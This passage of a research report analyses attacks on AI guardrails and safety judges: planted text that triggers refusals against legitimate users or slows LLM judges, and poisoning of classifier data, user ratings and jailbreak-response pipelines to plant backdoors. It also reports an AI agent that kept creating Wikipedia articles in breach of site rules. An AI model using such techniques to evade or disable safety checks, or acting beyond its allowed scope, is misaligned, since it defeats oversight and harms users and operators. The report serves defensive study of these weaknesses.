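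The first view also suggests that a model would be safer if it never learned the dangerous ability, because someone can probably find a way to use any ability that remains in the weights. Young mentions an experiment on versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, in which the version whose initial training included the full set of safety measures resisted abliteration best. This result is encouraging, but the larger models in Young's comparison have nearly 20 times as many parameters, and it is much harder to prevent models of that size from inferring what their training data left out.

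## Can attackers trigger guardrails against legitimate users?

Arditi and colleagues made a model refuse a harmless question about yoga by adding the refusal direction to its activations, but they needed access to the running model. An outsider can sometimes cause the same kind of refusal by planting text that ends up in a legitimate user's request, document or web page. The attacker wants that user to be blocked, so this is a denial-of-service attack, meaning one that keeps people from using a service. Like the earlier example of text planted in a shared document, this attack usually passes the removal test.

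Some planted text is nearly meaningless, and flagging it is an error. Other planted text contains a real request for something forbidden, so the guardrail flags it correctly but blocks a user who didn't write it. A more accurate classifier would ignore the meaningless text but still flag the forbidden request, so developers also have to decide what should happen to the user whose session contains it.

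### Text planted in a prompt template

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, appear to have made the first systematic study of this attack, an early version of which came out in October 2024. They assume that people reach an AI service through client software that wraps each request in a prompt template, a piece of standing text stored in a configuration file. The attacker can't touch the server but can alter the template, either through a security flaw in the client or by persuading people to adopt a template from elsewhere. Let u be a user's request, t the original template and t′ the altered one, and let ⊕ mean joining two texts. The guardrail f returns 1 for unsafe text and 0 for safe text. The attacker wants

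f(u ⊕ t) = 0 and f(u ⊕ t′) = 1

for every harmless request u.

The researchers used an automated search to keep the change hard to notice. The search started from an openly harmful sentence and repeatedly replaced and deleted words, favouring versions that were shorter and less like the original but that the guardrail still flagged. The result was usually a short piece of near-nonsense. When the search was limited to English words, about 30 characters were enough to make Llama Guard 3 block 97.4% of harmless requests, including general questions, programming tasks and maths problems.

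The table gives the share of harmless requests blocked when the search could use any characters. In the white-box tests, the search had access to the model's weights.

| System | Access | Text added at the end | At the start | At a random point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (original) | White-box | 96.3% | 68.0% | 53.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | White-box | 97.2% | 92.3% | 79.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | White-box | 98.8% | 94.4% | 83.5% |
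| Llama Guard 3 | Black-box | 85.1% | 86.6% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Black-box | 52.7% | 28.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | Black-box | 15.5% | 12.7% | 12.0% |

The attack worked better on each new generation of Llama Guard. The average block rate across all seven white-box settings rose from 75.5% to 89.5% and then to 93.2%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers have paid too little attention to false positives that attackers cause deliberately.

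They say GPT-4o resists the attack because it reasons before it answers. That is doubtful, because GPT-4o does not normally write out a chain of reasoning first. The difference may instead be that Llama Guard only labels the text, while GPT-4o has to answer it and can solve a maths problem despite a few odd words at the end. Text developed on Llama Guard 3 also made Llama Guard 2 block 65.8% of requests, but GPT-4o blocked only 0.7%. The main danger is therefore to services that use a public guardrail, which an attacker can often identify with a method like AP-Test.

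An attacker who can rewrite a configuration file could also disable the client or make the assistant give wrong answers, but Zhang and colleagues argue that refusals disrupt someone's work more stealthily than a shutdown. Their case study is AnythingLLM, a framework for building AI applications. It had 46 recorded vulnerabilities at the time, most involving improper file access. After the researchers altered an example application's template, almost every request failed.

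The attack would be more worrying if it worked from a shared document or a web page, where an attacker can plant text without breaking into anything. The tests that placed the string at random positions come closest to that situation, but their requests were at most about 3,000 characters long, and the attack got weaker as requests got longer. A 30-character string in a long report may have very little effect, for the same reason that guardrails miss unsafe passages surrounded by harmless text.

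Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on harmless questions paired with refusals. Ten such examples made GPT-3.5 refuse 57.4% of harmless requests and GPT-4o 2.3%. Another 20-example set taught the models to refuse only when a certain polite sentence appeared. GPT-3.5 refused 77.8% of requests with that sentence, and GPT-4o refused 12.5%. A person checking the template would be unlikely to suspect such a sentence. This method does not need a guardrail, since anyone who can retrain a model could instead train it to give useless answers.

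The attack still succeeded at least 40% of the time against two existing jailbreak defences. One randomly changes the text before the guardrail reads it, to try to break a fragile attack string, and the other adds text optimised to counteract the attack. With the optimised text, and with one form of random change, the guardrail also caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones. In the earlier example of a million requests, it would block about 100,000 harmless requests and miss at least 70 of the 100 harmful ones.

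### The refusal test string

According to Anthropic's documentation from September 2025, when a classifier stopped an answer partway, the refusal came without a message, so developers had to write their own. They also had to check that their software could handle the interruption, so Anthropic published a test string that made Claude refuse without a real request for something forbidden.

clawtom (2026), in *The Refusal String Attack*, compares it to the EICAR test file, a harmless string that antivirus products flag by design so that people can check a scanner without handling real malware. Both strings cause a known response on demand. But people normally run the EICAR test on their own computers, whereas anyone could put Anthropic's string where someone else's assistant would read it. The consequences also differed. A scanner that detects the EICAR file normally isolates that one file,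 but the refusal string stopped the whole conversation in which Claude had read it.

The string worked because Claude's safety system did not distinguish a developer's test from a stranger's text that the assistant had fetched. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, lists places where an attacker could plant it, including support tickets, wiki pages, error logs and group chats. Many applications send the whole conversation to the model again with each new message, so the string could keep triggering refusals long after Claude first read it. Anthropic's documentation warned that refusals would continue until the developer removed or changed the refused turn, so in an application that did not do this, one planted copy could block a conversation.

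In March 2026, Wikipedia editors used the string against TomWikiAssist, a Claude-based agent that had been creating articles in breach of the site's rules. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that the agent fell silent after an editor posted the string. The post by clawtom, which the agent itself generated, says that a scheduled program fetched the agent's Wikipedia talk page, and each time the session ended without an error message. The logs showed violations of Anthropic's usage policy, which suggested that the agent was misbehaving. Removing the Wikipedia task did not help, probably because earlier runs had left the string in the stored context. Finding the cause took twelve hours of debugging.

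The operator then cleared the context and changed the code to replace the string before it reached the model. When an editor posted the string again, it had no effect. The agent's own account is weak evidence by itself, but The Wikipedian reports that an editor found the code change in the project's public history.

Because of those log entries, a provider that suspends accounts after repeated blocks could also suspend a victim who only opened a malicious web page.

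The string also appealed to people who wanted to keep Claude away from their work. Aphyr, a blogger tired of spam written by language models, added it to every page of a personal site. When Aphyr asked Claude about one of the pages, the interface paused the chat and cited its safety filters. The method was unreliable because Claude often read a stored copy of a page, and the string seemed to work only in one kind of formatting. Site owners may reasonably want to block unwanted software, but this method also ended the sessions of readers who wanted a summary.

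A refusal can also help someone avoid scrutiny. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* describes an automated audit in which a model reads a document and decides which checks to run. If the document contains the string, the model stops before any check starts, and the record may look like a normal, completed audit. Frichette adds that customers could plant the string in their own sessions to stop a compliance bot from examining them.

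According to Frichette, Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026. Frichette had classed it as a risk in how developers combine untrusted text with prompts rather than a vulnerability in Claude. That is partly fair, since a careful developer could filter the string. But each developer had to discover the problem separately, and Anthropic could fix it once for all of them. The documentation told developers to send the string as their prompt, so a system that reacted only when the string was the entire prompt would have worked just as well for them. A test setting in the request would be safer still, because someone who can only write text on a web page can't change it.

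### Malware that carries text about weapons

Removing one reserved string does not prevent attackers from planting text that a model has good reason to refuse. On 8 June 2026, attackers published malicious versions of six Python packages on PyPI, the public library of Python code. Researchers use these packages in genetics and machine learning. The malware stole passwords and access keys and tried to spread to other software that its victims maintained. The six packages were part of a wave that affected at least 29, according to a count by the security company StepSecurity cited in SecurityWeek's *Over 100 NPM, PyPI Packages Hit in New Shai-Hulud Supply Chain Attacks*.

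In *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens*, Raj (2026) describes a JavaScript file of more than five megabytes that opens with a 99-line comment, which is text that a computer skips when it runs a program. The comment contains a statement that safety rules no longer apply and a request for instructions for making biological and nuclear weapons. The malware's working code comes immediately after it.

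The comment has no effect on the program, so it was probably meant for an AI scanner. Security companies increasingly use language models to examine new packages, and a model trained to refuse requests about weapons might refuse to examine this one. The legitimate user in that case is the security analyst, whose request contains the attacker's text. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* says the comment "appears designed for AI-mediated analysis".

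StepSecurity instead describes the planted text as an instruction to ignore the code and report the package as safe. Its account also conflicts with Raj's on which part of the same release starts the malware, so the two companies may have examined different variants. The difference in the planted text affects the removal test. An instruction to report a file as clean is ordinary prompt injection and could work on a model with no safety training, but the weapons text can cause a refusal only if the model or a filter around it refuses such requests.

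These analyses are good evidence that the attackers planted the text, but none of them reports a scanner that refused to read the file or wrongly passed it. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* labels a false "clean" verdict as observed, but it documents only the planted instruction, not a scanner that followed it. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* claimed in its headline that scanners skip the malicious code, but Socket had said only that the text can cause refusals or confusion in weak systems.

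The detections do not prove that the trick fails, either. Endor Labs, the security company that published Raj's analysis, reported the six packages to PyPI, and they were quarantined within 30 minutes. Raj does not say whether a language model helped find them. Socket's AI scanner flagged a related package, but that package did not include the file with the weapons text. A fair test would run the same scanner on the malware with and without the comment and count the refusals. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* tested a similar trick, in which comments tell AI reviewers that malicious code is harmless, and found that the effect depended on the model and the proportion of comments to code.

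Socket stressed that conventional detection methods still worked, and Schneier (2026) repeated the point in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*. These methods don't involve deciding whether it is acceptable to discuss weapons. YARA rules search files for patterns found in known malware. Entropy checks look for the randomness typical of encrypted or compressed code. A parser converts a program into a tree of its working parts, which normally leaves out comments. Analysts can also extract readable strings, undo the code's obfuscation, or write detection rules based on what a program does when it runs.

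Some warning signs were visible without reading the code. The attackers uploaded all six packages in under a minute with a JavaScript tool that Python developers do not normally use for publishing, and none of the new versions matched a release in the projects' public code repositories. But Raj reports that stolen data began reaching the attackers' account within about 20 minutes, so if a refusal delays a scanner, more victims could install the malware.

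### Handling refusals that an attacker may have caused

Zscaler recommends keeping the content of a scanned file strictly separate from the scanner's instructions, so that the model treats the file as data. This should help most against text that gives orders, but it may not help against text about weapons, which a safety classifier can flag wherever it appears. For code, the scanner can remove comments before the model sees the file. A commenter on Schneier's post pointed out that attackers could move the text into variable names, which a program needs, though their wording doesn't affect how it runs. Software can replace those names automatically, but analysts then lose any clues in the originals.

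A scanner should also count a refusal as an unresolved alert. Zscaler warns that a system fails open, letting the malware through, if it treats "refused to analyze" as "clean". Olejnik suggests recording the assessment as incomplete and retrying with a method that does not use a language model. The attacker's text then draws attention to the file, because a genetics package has no obvious reason to contain a request for a nuclear weapon. If a scanner checks 10,000 new packages a day and refuses one harmless package in 1,000, people have ten extra packages to review each day. That seems acceptable, although an attacker could overload the reviewers by uploading many packages that trigger refusals.

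Escalating the alert still leaves an ordinary user without an answer, so they need a different response. The application could drop the web page or document that caused the refusal, say which one it was, and continue with the rest. Olejnik also advises processing items separately so that one refusal cannot stop a whole batch, and clawtom suggests fetching pages in a separate process from the reasoning. Both arrangements are unsafe if the system silently omits the refused item, since someone may have planted the triggering text to keep that item from being read.

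Removing reserved strings is easy and works well as long as the filter covers every route into the model, including search results, tool output and stored conversations. The TomWikiAssist case shows why stored conversations matter. But a filter can remove only strings its developer knows about, and the search Zhang and colleagues used can produce a new string for each attack.

Developers therefore need to measure how easily an attacker can cause false positives. One possible measure is

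F(k) = max over s of the share of harmless requests u for which f(u ⊕ s) = 1,

where s is any added text of at most k characters. F(0) is the ordinary false positive rate. Nobody can try every possible string, so a test gives only a lower limit, but even that can be revealing. The results for Llama Guard 3 put F(30) at roughly 97% or more.

The added text should be harmless, or the measure will count correct flags as errors. Some of the study's strings contained violent or sexual words, so a few of those blocks may have been justified. When Zhang and colleagues banned a list of toxic words, the search needed about 49 characters instead of 30, but Llama Guard 3 still blocked 97.6% of harmless requests.

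Training a guardrail on such examples might reduce these errors, but it could also teach the guardrail to ignore alarming text in unusual contexts, including some disguised harmful requests. Developers would have to measure the miss rate on disguised requests before and after the training to know whether the change was worthwhile.

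## Can a guardrail be overloaded?

An agent has to wait for its guardrail's verdict before it acts, so planted text can disrupt a user's work just by slowing the guardrail down. If a decision that should take seconds takes minutes, the user loses the service even when the verdict is correct.

LLM judges are especially vulnerable to overload. A classifier that returns only a score uses roughly the same amount of computation for any two inputs of equal length. A judge writes an analysis before giving a verdict, and the computation it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens it writes. Many judges check every action an agent proposes. If such a judge also reads what the agent has fetched, one planted page can prolong every later check while the page remains in the agent's context.

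### Text shaped like a safety analysis

Earlier slowdown attacks mostly give a model an extra problem to solve. *OverThink* (2025) describes such an attack on reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, and warns that users may run into output limits and pay for incomplete or empty responses. Judges largely ignore planted puzzles because they are instructed to assess the text, not to solve it. Zhou and colleagues tried OverThink and five other methods on a judge built on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and none made its reasoning more than 1.2 times as long. They had to guess at parts of two of the six methods because the code was not public.

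Their own attack, which they published in June 2026 and call reasoning-extension denial of service, uses the imitation analysis form described earlier. The form gives the judge more of its normal work, and the judge may then repeat the pattern. When a judge got stuck, its attention to the section headings in its own output was 9.6 times the usual level. Its uncertainty about the next token also halved, which suggests that it was mostly continuing a pattern rather than weighing evidence.

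The researchers developed the text on TS-Guard-8B, an open guardrail whose full output they could read, and then used it unchanged on seven other models. They tested it in situations from three public collections of agent tasks. The text made the models' reasoning 13 to 63 times as long as harmless text of the same length did. The paper's summary describes this as an increase in tokens across eight further models, but the detailed results are in characters, and the eight models include TS-Guard-8B.

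DeepSeek-V3.2 had the largest increase. The three commercial models, all from their developers' smaller and cheaper lines, had increases of 24 to 28 times. Many of the longest responses were loops that stopped only because of the output limit, so the highest ratios depend partly on where the researchers set it.

### Delays in working agents

Zhou and colleagues then attacked guardrails in four agent systems, adapting the text to each. In their introduction, they present all four peaks as increases in latency (the time a user waits for a result), but two are token counts.

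| System | What the figures measure | Average increase | Highest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands (coding agent), text in a project's introductory file | Tokens | 25.9× | 36.3× |
| LangGraph (several cooperating agents), text in their messages | Time | 8.0× | 148× |
| BrowserGym (web agent) | Time | 27.6× | 131× |
| OSWorld (desktop agent) | Tokens | – | 18× |

Suppose a coding agent needs 20 checks that normally take 2 seconds each, for a total of 40 seconds. If the planted text made every check take 36.3 times as long, the total would be about 24 minutes. If it affected only five of the checks, the total would be about six and a half minutes.

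Both results assume that time grows in proportion to the number of tokens, which may overstate the delay. The paper's estimate that the time per OpenHands task would rise from 138 seconds to over 59 minutes appears to rest on the same assumption. An ordinary OpenHands step took 9.2 seconds but included only 84 tokens of safety reasoning, so much of that time was probably spent on other work that the attack would not prolong.

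The BrowserGym and LangGraph peaks are measured times. In the worst BrowserGym case, a shopping task with 15 steps, the judge's checks took 22 minutes instead of about ten seconds. The slowest LangGraph check took 731 seconds instead of about five. Checks this slow were uncommon in LangGraph, where the effect also varied by subject. On average, the judge wrote 12.3 times as many tokens in healthcare tasks, but only 1.3 times as many in legal ones.

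The OSWorld result is the weakest evidence for the attack. Its guardrail, ShieldAgent, is trained to give a short analysis and stop after about 170 tokens. To get the 18-fold increase, the researchers forced it to keep going, which made each action's checks take 14.4 times as long. An attacker who can only plant text could not do this, and the researchers assume that the attacker cannot change how the guardrail runs. The experiment is better evidence that training a guardrail to answer briefly protects it.

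### Delays for other people's agents

Several agents often share one guardrail. If it handles requests in order, a slow check delays every request behind it, including those from agents that never encountered the planted text. The slowest LangGraph check took 731 seconds, long enough for about 148 normal checks.

Zhou and colleagues tested this with four worker agents that took turns using the same judge. When one worker had read planted text, the others waited between 113 and 146 seconds, and the system completed 23.3% less work overall. The slowdown is serious, but well short of the paralysis the paper's summary describes.

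A team of agents can also multiply the delay. When one agent passed a document to three specialist agents, the document triggered three separate checks. When agents worked in sequence, each check added to the wait. A file planted in a shared code repository stays there for the next developer whose agent opens it, so the attacker does not have to act again.

A larger guardrail service with many copies of the judge would keep working if one copy got stuck. The attacker would need enough poisoned requests to arrive at once to occupy most of the copies, which is harder when planted text takes effect only after someone's agent happens to read it.

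### What happens when the limit is reached

An operator can stop long checks by limiting the judge's time or output. Zhou and colleagues tested a 30-second limit on ten shopping tasks in BrowserGym, once with a fail-open rule and once with a fail-closed one.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Tokens written by the judge per task |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 793 |
| Attack, no 30-second limit | 4 of 10 | 31,203 |
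| Attack, allow the action after 30 seconds | 6 of 10 | 2,409 |
| Attack, block the action after 30 seconds | 3 of 10 | 5,644 |

With the fail-open rule, the agent completed a purchase in 11 steps, and the judge timed out on ten of them, so the agent entered payment details and placed the order almost entirely unchecked. The fail-closed rule blocked 34 of 55 actions. The fail-open system completed more tasks under attack than the system did without an attack. The researchers suggest that timeouts removed some wrongful blocks, but with only ten tasks, the difference could easily be chance.

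They conclude that the attacker wins either way. But the limit did cut the judge's output by more than 80%, which reduces the operator's costs and the delay for others using the same judge. An attacker who wants to stop work needs only to cause a delay, while one who wants to exploit a fail-open system must also get the agent to attempt something harmful. An operator who chooses fail-closed accepts some loss of service to prevent the second attack.

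When a guardrail's check fails, the system can block some actions and still allow others. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, blocks ordinary actions when its check fails but approves a few emergency actions in advance, so the robot can still stop moving, release a dangerous force, return to a marked safe position or call for help. Similarly, a web agent could keep reading pages while it waits for permission to pay.

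Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes a mostly fail-closed system. If the company's server gives no verdict on an action, for example because the check times out, Claude Code denies the action, and it may stop the agent's turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict. However, when one agent finishes work for another and the judge is unavailable to review its report, the report goes through with a note to verify the work. This is less risky than letting a command through, because any command the receiving agent then issues still goes through the normal checks.

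A system should also distinguish a missing verdict from a verdict of "unsafe". Anthropic has a separate error message for when the judge's model is unavailable and so cannot determine whether the action is safe. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for a similar judge in its coding agent Codex, says that Codex tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove an action unsafe. If a system confused the two, the agent might give up on a harmless approach, and the operator would find it harder to tell an overload from an attempt to do something dangerous.

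### Filters and stronger judges

Filtering the planted text before it reached the judge did not work in Zhou and colleagues' test. A common prompt-injection classifier gave the text less than a 0.1% chance of being an attack, although it gave familiar injections a score of 100%. The researchers expect filters that look for unnatural text to fail too, because the planted text reads fluently. A filter trained on this attack might do better, but it would have to tell planted text apart from genuine security policies and audit forms, which have much the same structure.

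The researchers also argue that a more capable judge makes the problem worse because it follows the planted structure more faithfully. Their results do not settle this. In BrowserGym, the same text increased latency 27.6 times for GPT-4o mini, but only 6.9 times for DeepSeek-R1 (a reasoning model) and 2.8 times for Qwen3.5-9B (the model they developed the text on). Reasoning models write more to begin with, so a smaller ratio can still mean a longer wait. Comparing small and large models from the same family, trained the same way, would be a better test.

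### Giving the judge less to read and less to do

Anthropic's judge does not receive tool results, so text planted in them cannot affect it directly. The paper compares Claude Code to OpenHands, where a single model does the work and rates the risk of its own actions, but Anthropic's documentation describes a separate judge. The researchers could not see the output of commercial coding guardrails and tested none of them, so the OpenHands result is little evidence about Claude Code. An attacker might still get the agent to copy long text into a command, which is part of the judge's input. Withholding tool results also removes some context the judge could use. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the judge's input doesn't show whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or invented it.

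OpenAI's judge does read tool outputs, which makes it more exposed, but it runs less often. Codex works inside a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can reach, and the judge reviews only requests to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative example from OpenAI's internal use in which 720 of 10,000 actions needed review. At that rate, an agent taking 20 actions would need one or two reviews. Even if each review took 36.3 times as long as a normal 2-second check, the total delay would be under two and a half minutes. The proportion of actions that need review varies between projects, and an attacker could try to steer the agent towards such actions.

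A short first check can further reduce the number of long ones. The first stage of Anthropic's two-stage judge writes a single token, yes or no, so planted text cannot make it write for longer. It sends 8.5% of harmless commands to the slower second stage. An attacker who could prolong the second stage would delay only those commands, unless the planted text also made the first stage flag more.

The first stage also gives the operator a better fallback. If the second stage runs out of time, the system can keep the first stage's verdict and block the action. This would bring back the false positives that the second stage normally removes, but it would still block fewer actions than a single-stage judge that failed closed on every check, which would block everything.

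An operator who runs the judge could also watch its output for the repetition that Zhou and colleagues observed and stop a loop early. They did not test this, and a stopped check still produces no verdict, so the operator would need one of the fallbacks above.

### Separate queues and human review

Giving each customer a separate queue, or a maximum share of the judge's time, would stop planted text read by one customer's agent from delaying other customers, but that customer would still be delayed. It also helps less within a team of agents, since a supervisor that needs all four workers' results has to wait for the slowest. Reserved capacity costs money even when idle, so a small operator may prefer one shared queue with a strict time limit. Zhou and colleagues tested neither arrangement against their attack.

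A human could decide the cases in which the judge runs out of time, but an attacker can create many of them. The 34 blocked actions in the BrowserGym test would have interrupted the user three or four times per shopping task. People also become less careful as interruptions accumulate. When Anthropic hid one dangerous command among its testers' permission prompts, the testers blocked it about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. An attacker could cause a series of harmless timeouts first and attempt the harmful action once the user has stopped reading the prompts.

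Human review is more promising if the system asks rarely and shows people more than one command. Anthropic reports that users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans its agent presents for approval. Users probably reject some of those plans because they disagree about the work rather than because they are concerned about safety. Still, after two or three timeouts, an agent could pause, name the document that was in its context each time, and ask the user to approve a plan for the remaining steps. Someone running an agent overnight won't be there to answer, so the system still needs a default, which should be to block for payments or deletions.

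An operator needs to limit the agent's work as well as the judge's. *OTora*, a framework for testing agents, covers attacks that make the agent reason longer or use more tools while its answers stay correct.

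## Can the data behind safety components be poisoned?

Poisoning means inserting or altering training data or feedback so that the trained model misbehaves. It can make a guardrail generally worse or plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger is present. This can do more lasting damage than text planted to slow down a judge, which stops working once it leaves the agent's context. Unlike removing a model's refusals after release, poisoning can affect a hosted model whose weights stay private.

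Who can poison the data depends on where it comes from. Employees and contractors can edit a classifier's training examples. Annotators and users supply the ratings used to train a model. Outsiders can only send requests, but some guardrails are trained on requests that got past an earlier version. Researchers have carried out successful attacks through all three routes in experiments, but none of their studies documents a deliberate attack of this kind on a deployed safety component.

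### Insiders who edit a classifier's examples

An insider could poison a classifier's training data by adding a few harmful requests that contain a secret phrase and labelling them harmless. The classifier then learns to let through anything with that phrase, while still blocking most other harmful requests. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (April 2026) measured how few examples this takes. The work came from Anthropic's fellowship programme and concerns the kind of classifier Anthropic uses to guard its own models.

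The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model, to detect requests related to biological harm. They used training sets of about 8,000, 16,500 and 33,000 examples, added up to 32 poisoned ones, and ran each combination three times. With 32 poisoned examples, the phrase got harmful requests past the classifier nearly 100% of the time at every size, even though the poisoned share fell from 0.4% of the smallest set to 0.1% of the largest.

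They then trained Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on the company's internal classifier data. With 32 poisoned examples, the phrase worked on 67 of 100 harmful requests unlike those in the training data, and with 128 it worked on all 100. These training sets also included material meant to hide the damage. In the Qwen experiments, such material had raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 32 to 256, which may be why 32 were not enough here. The researchers trained the internal classifier only once per setting, so a second run might have given a figure quite different from 67.

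A backdoor can weaken a classifier in other ways. The poisoned Qwen classifiers did about as well as clean ones on plainly worded harmful requests but missed more requests wrapped in jailbreak text. A developer might notice the extra misses, but they often disappeared with other realistic mixtures of training data, and neither poisoned version of the internal classifier let through many more jailbreaks than the clean one.

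This is why red-teamers, the people a developer asks to attack its system before release, could miss the backdoor. They look for inputs that get past the classifier, and a well-hidden backdoor makes almost none of the inputs they try more likely to succeed. They would have to guess the phrase, and even a phrase of five words picked at random from a list of 10,000 is one of 10²⁰ possibilities. Bowers and colleagues suggest that a program with access to the classifier's scores might find the phrase by repeated guessing, but they did not test this.

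Their evidence that the backdoor is easy to plant is stronger than their evidence that it is hard to notice. They used fixed collections of attacks, whereas human red-teamers adapt to what they find and might have spotted a weakness those collections missed. They also tested only one trigger phrase.

Under the removal test, the backdoor is a form of evasion, but it is worse than an ordinary miss because it works reliably and the classifier still passes the developer's tests.

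### Why a constant number matters

The same pattern had already appeared in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text. In the main experiments of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on text that included documents designed to make them write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Anthropic, which worked on the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reports that 250 of these documents reliably planted the backdoor at every model size, while 100 did not.

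An attack with 250 poisoned documents succeeded on both the smallest model and the largest, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text. Those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If success depended on the percentage of poisoned text, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 for the largest.

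When a backdoor needs a constant number of poisoned examples, adding clean data does not weaken it and makes the poison harder to find. Suppose a reviewer reads 500 randomly chosen examples from a classifier's training set. If the set has 8,000 examples and 32 are poisoned, the reviewer has about an 87% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example. In a set of 33,000 with the same 32 poisoned examples, the chance falls to about 39%, although the backdoor works just as well.

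Clean data may fail to cancel the poison because most of it is unrelated to the poisoned examples. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in user ratings. They suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while the clean ones mostly push it in unrelated directions. This explanation fits a secret phrase especially well, since no clean example contains the phrase and so none can teach the model to ignore it.

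When Anthropic published the pretraining result, it cautioned that the pattern might not hold for larger models or for harder goals than producing gibberish, such as bypassing guardrails. The later classifier study suggests that the pattern does extend to guardrails, but its largest training set was only four times the size of its smallest. Anthropic also argued that outside attackers find it harder to get a chosen web page into the training data than to write enough poisoned text. An insider who edits classifier data already has that access, so an attack needing only a few poisoned examples is more worrying in that case.

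### Ratings from annotators and users

Developers who train a model on people's ratings often first train a reward model, which learns to predict the ratings and then scores the main model's answers. *Universal jailbreak backdoors from poisoned human feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) is an early study of how ratings data can carry a backdoor. Hillel and colleagues class its attack among those that need privileged access to the training process. They wanted to know instead what an ordinary user could achieve with only prompts and a thumbs-up button.

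Such a user can't write the answer that gets rated, so the attacker in their study gets the model to produce a false answer some of the time and approves it whenever it appears. The researchers simulated this with Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, and 2,000 ratings, including 200 from the attacker. In multiple-choice questions, the trained model picked a false claim about an invented animal up to 65% of the time, compared with 5% before training. For false financial news, 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate from 34% to 73%.

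The multiple-choice results make the attack look stronger than it is. When the model wrote its own answers about invented animals or financial news, it mostly reverted to its pre-attack answers. In a preliminary run where half of 10,000 ratings were poisoned, only 16% of the answers contained the false claim. The effect was also much smaller with a second training method, at about 11% on multiple-choice questions, although the paper describes the two methods as comparable.

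With 200 poisoned ratings, however, 60% of the programs the model wrote contained the security flaw the attacker had favoured. The researchers think it is easier to make a model prefer something it can already do than to teach it a new fact. If so, safety training may be among the easier targets, because a model that refuses a harmful request can often already answer it. The researchers did not test whether safety training is easier to attack.

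The known cases outside the laboratory are much weaker evidence. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) shows a real conversation in which a user gave positive feedback on a model's jailbroken answers. Unfiltered feedback can therefore reward unsafe behaviour, but this user may just have liked the answers. Hillel and colleagues also cite OpenAI's disclosure in April 2025 that GPT-4o had become sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree with users. They treat that as a risk of learning from ordinary feedback and describe deliberate manipulation as a separate, less studied problem.

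Because dilution doesn't help much, a developer has to limit or filter what each user contributes. With a cap of five ratings per account, an attacker would need 20 accounts to submit 100 ratings, which is inconvenient but not very difficult. The developer could also discard ratings of answers that mostly repeat text from the user's own prompt, since an attacker could get a false claim into an answer by having the model repeat it.

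A more formal approach is to calculate a guaranteed limit on the damage any attacker could do. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops such a limit for systems that keep learning while an attacker adapts to them, and applies it to ratings of helpfulness and correctness. The reward model in that experiment was a simple weighted sum of text features, so the guarantee is still far from covering the training of a large assistant.

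### Learning from attacks that got through

Guardrails need updating as people find new jailbreaks, and Rapid Response is a method for doing this quickly. When someone discovers a jailbreak that got past the classifier, a language model writes several variations of it, and the developer trains the next version of the classifier on them. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses this method in its safeguards. The method turns a few examples into a lot of training data, which also multiplies the influence of whoever wrote the examples.

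The researchers rebuilt the process around LlamaGuard 4 12B and simulated an attacker who could submit jailbreaks but not change the labels or the harmless examples. They hid instructions in working jailbreaks so that the model writing the variations produced training text the attacker had chosen. Eighteen such submissions supplied about 1% of the 6,000 training examples.

That was enough to make the classifier block harmless requests on a chosen subject.

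| What the attacker targeted | Harmless requests on the target blocked |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 100% |
| Professional law | 98% |
| Mentions of ChatGPT | 95% |
| High-school biology | 47% |

The classifier blocked an average of 77.8% of harmless questions on five targeted subjects, compared with 4.7% on other subjects. The attacker could therefore cause serious trouble for lawyers or a competitor without raising the overall false positive rate much. Another version of the attack made the classifier miss up to 96% of harmful requests that contained a chosen feature. This is surprising because every poisoned example was labeled "unsafe", which one would expect to make a classifier block more.

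The false positives pass the removal test because, without a classifier that learns from traffic, an outsider who sends a few requests would not have this way to make an assistant refuse other people's questions about law. The victims also don't need to open a poisoned document or use an altered template, which the earlier refusal attacks required.

The experiment reveals a weakness in the design but does not show that anyone could poison Anthropic's version. The 18 submissions were 2% of the 900 jailbreaks the researchers started from, and a company that sees many more jailbreaks might select none of the attacker's. A real pipeline may also check the variations before training. The researchers generated the variations with Google's Gemini models because GPT and Claude refused the task, so the hidden instructions might work less well on the model a developer uses.

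### A guardrail that updates itself in production

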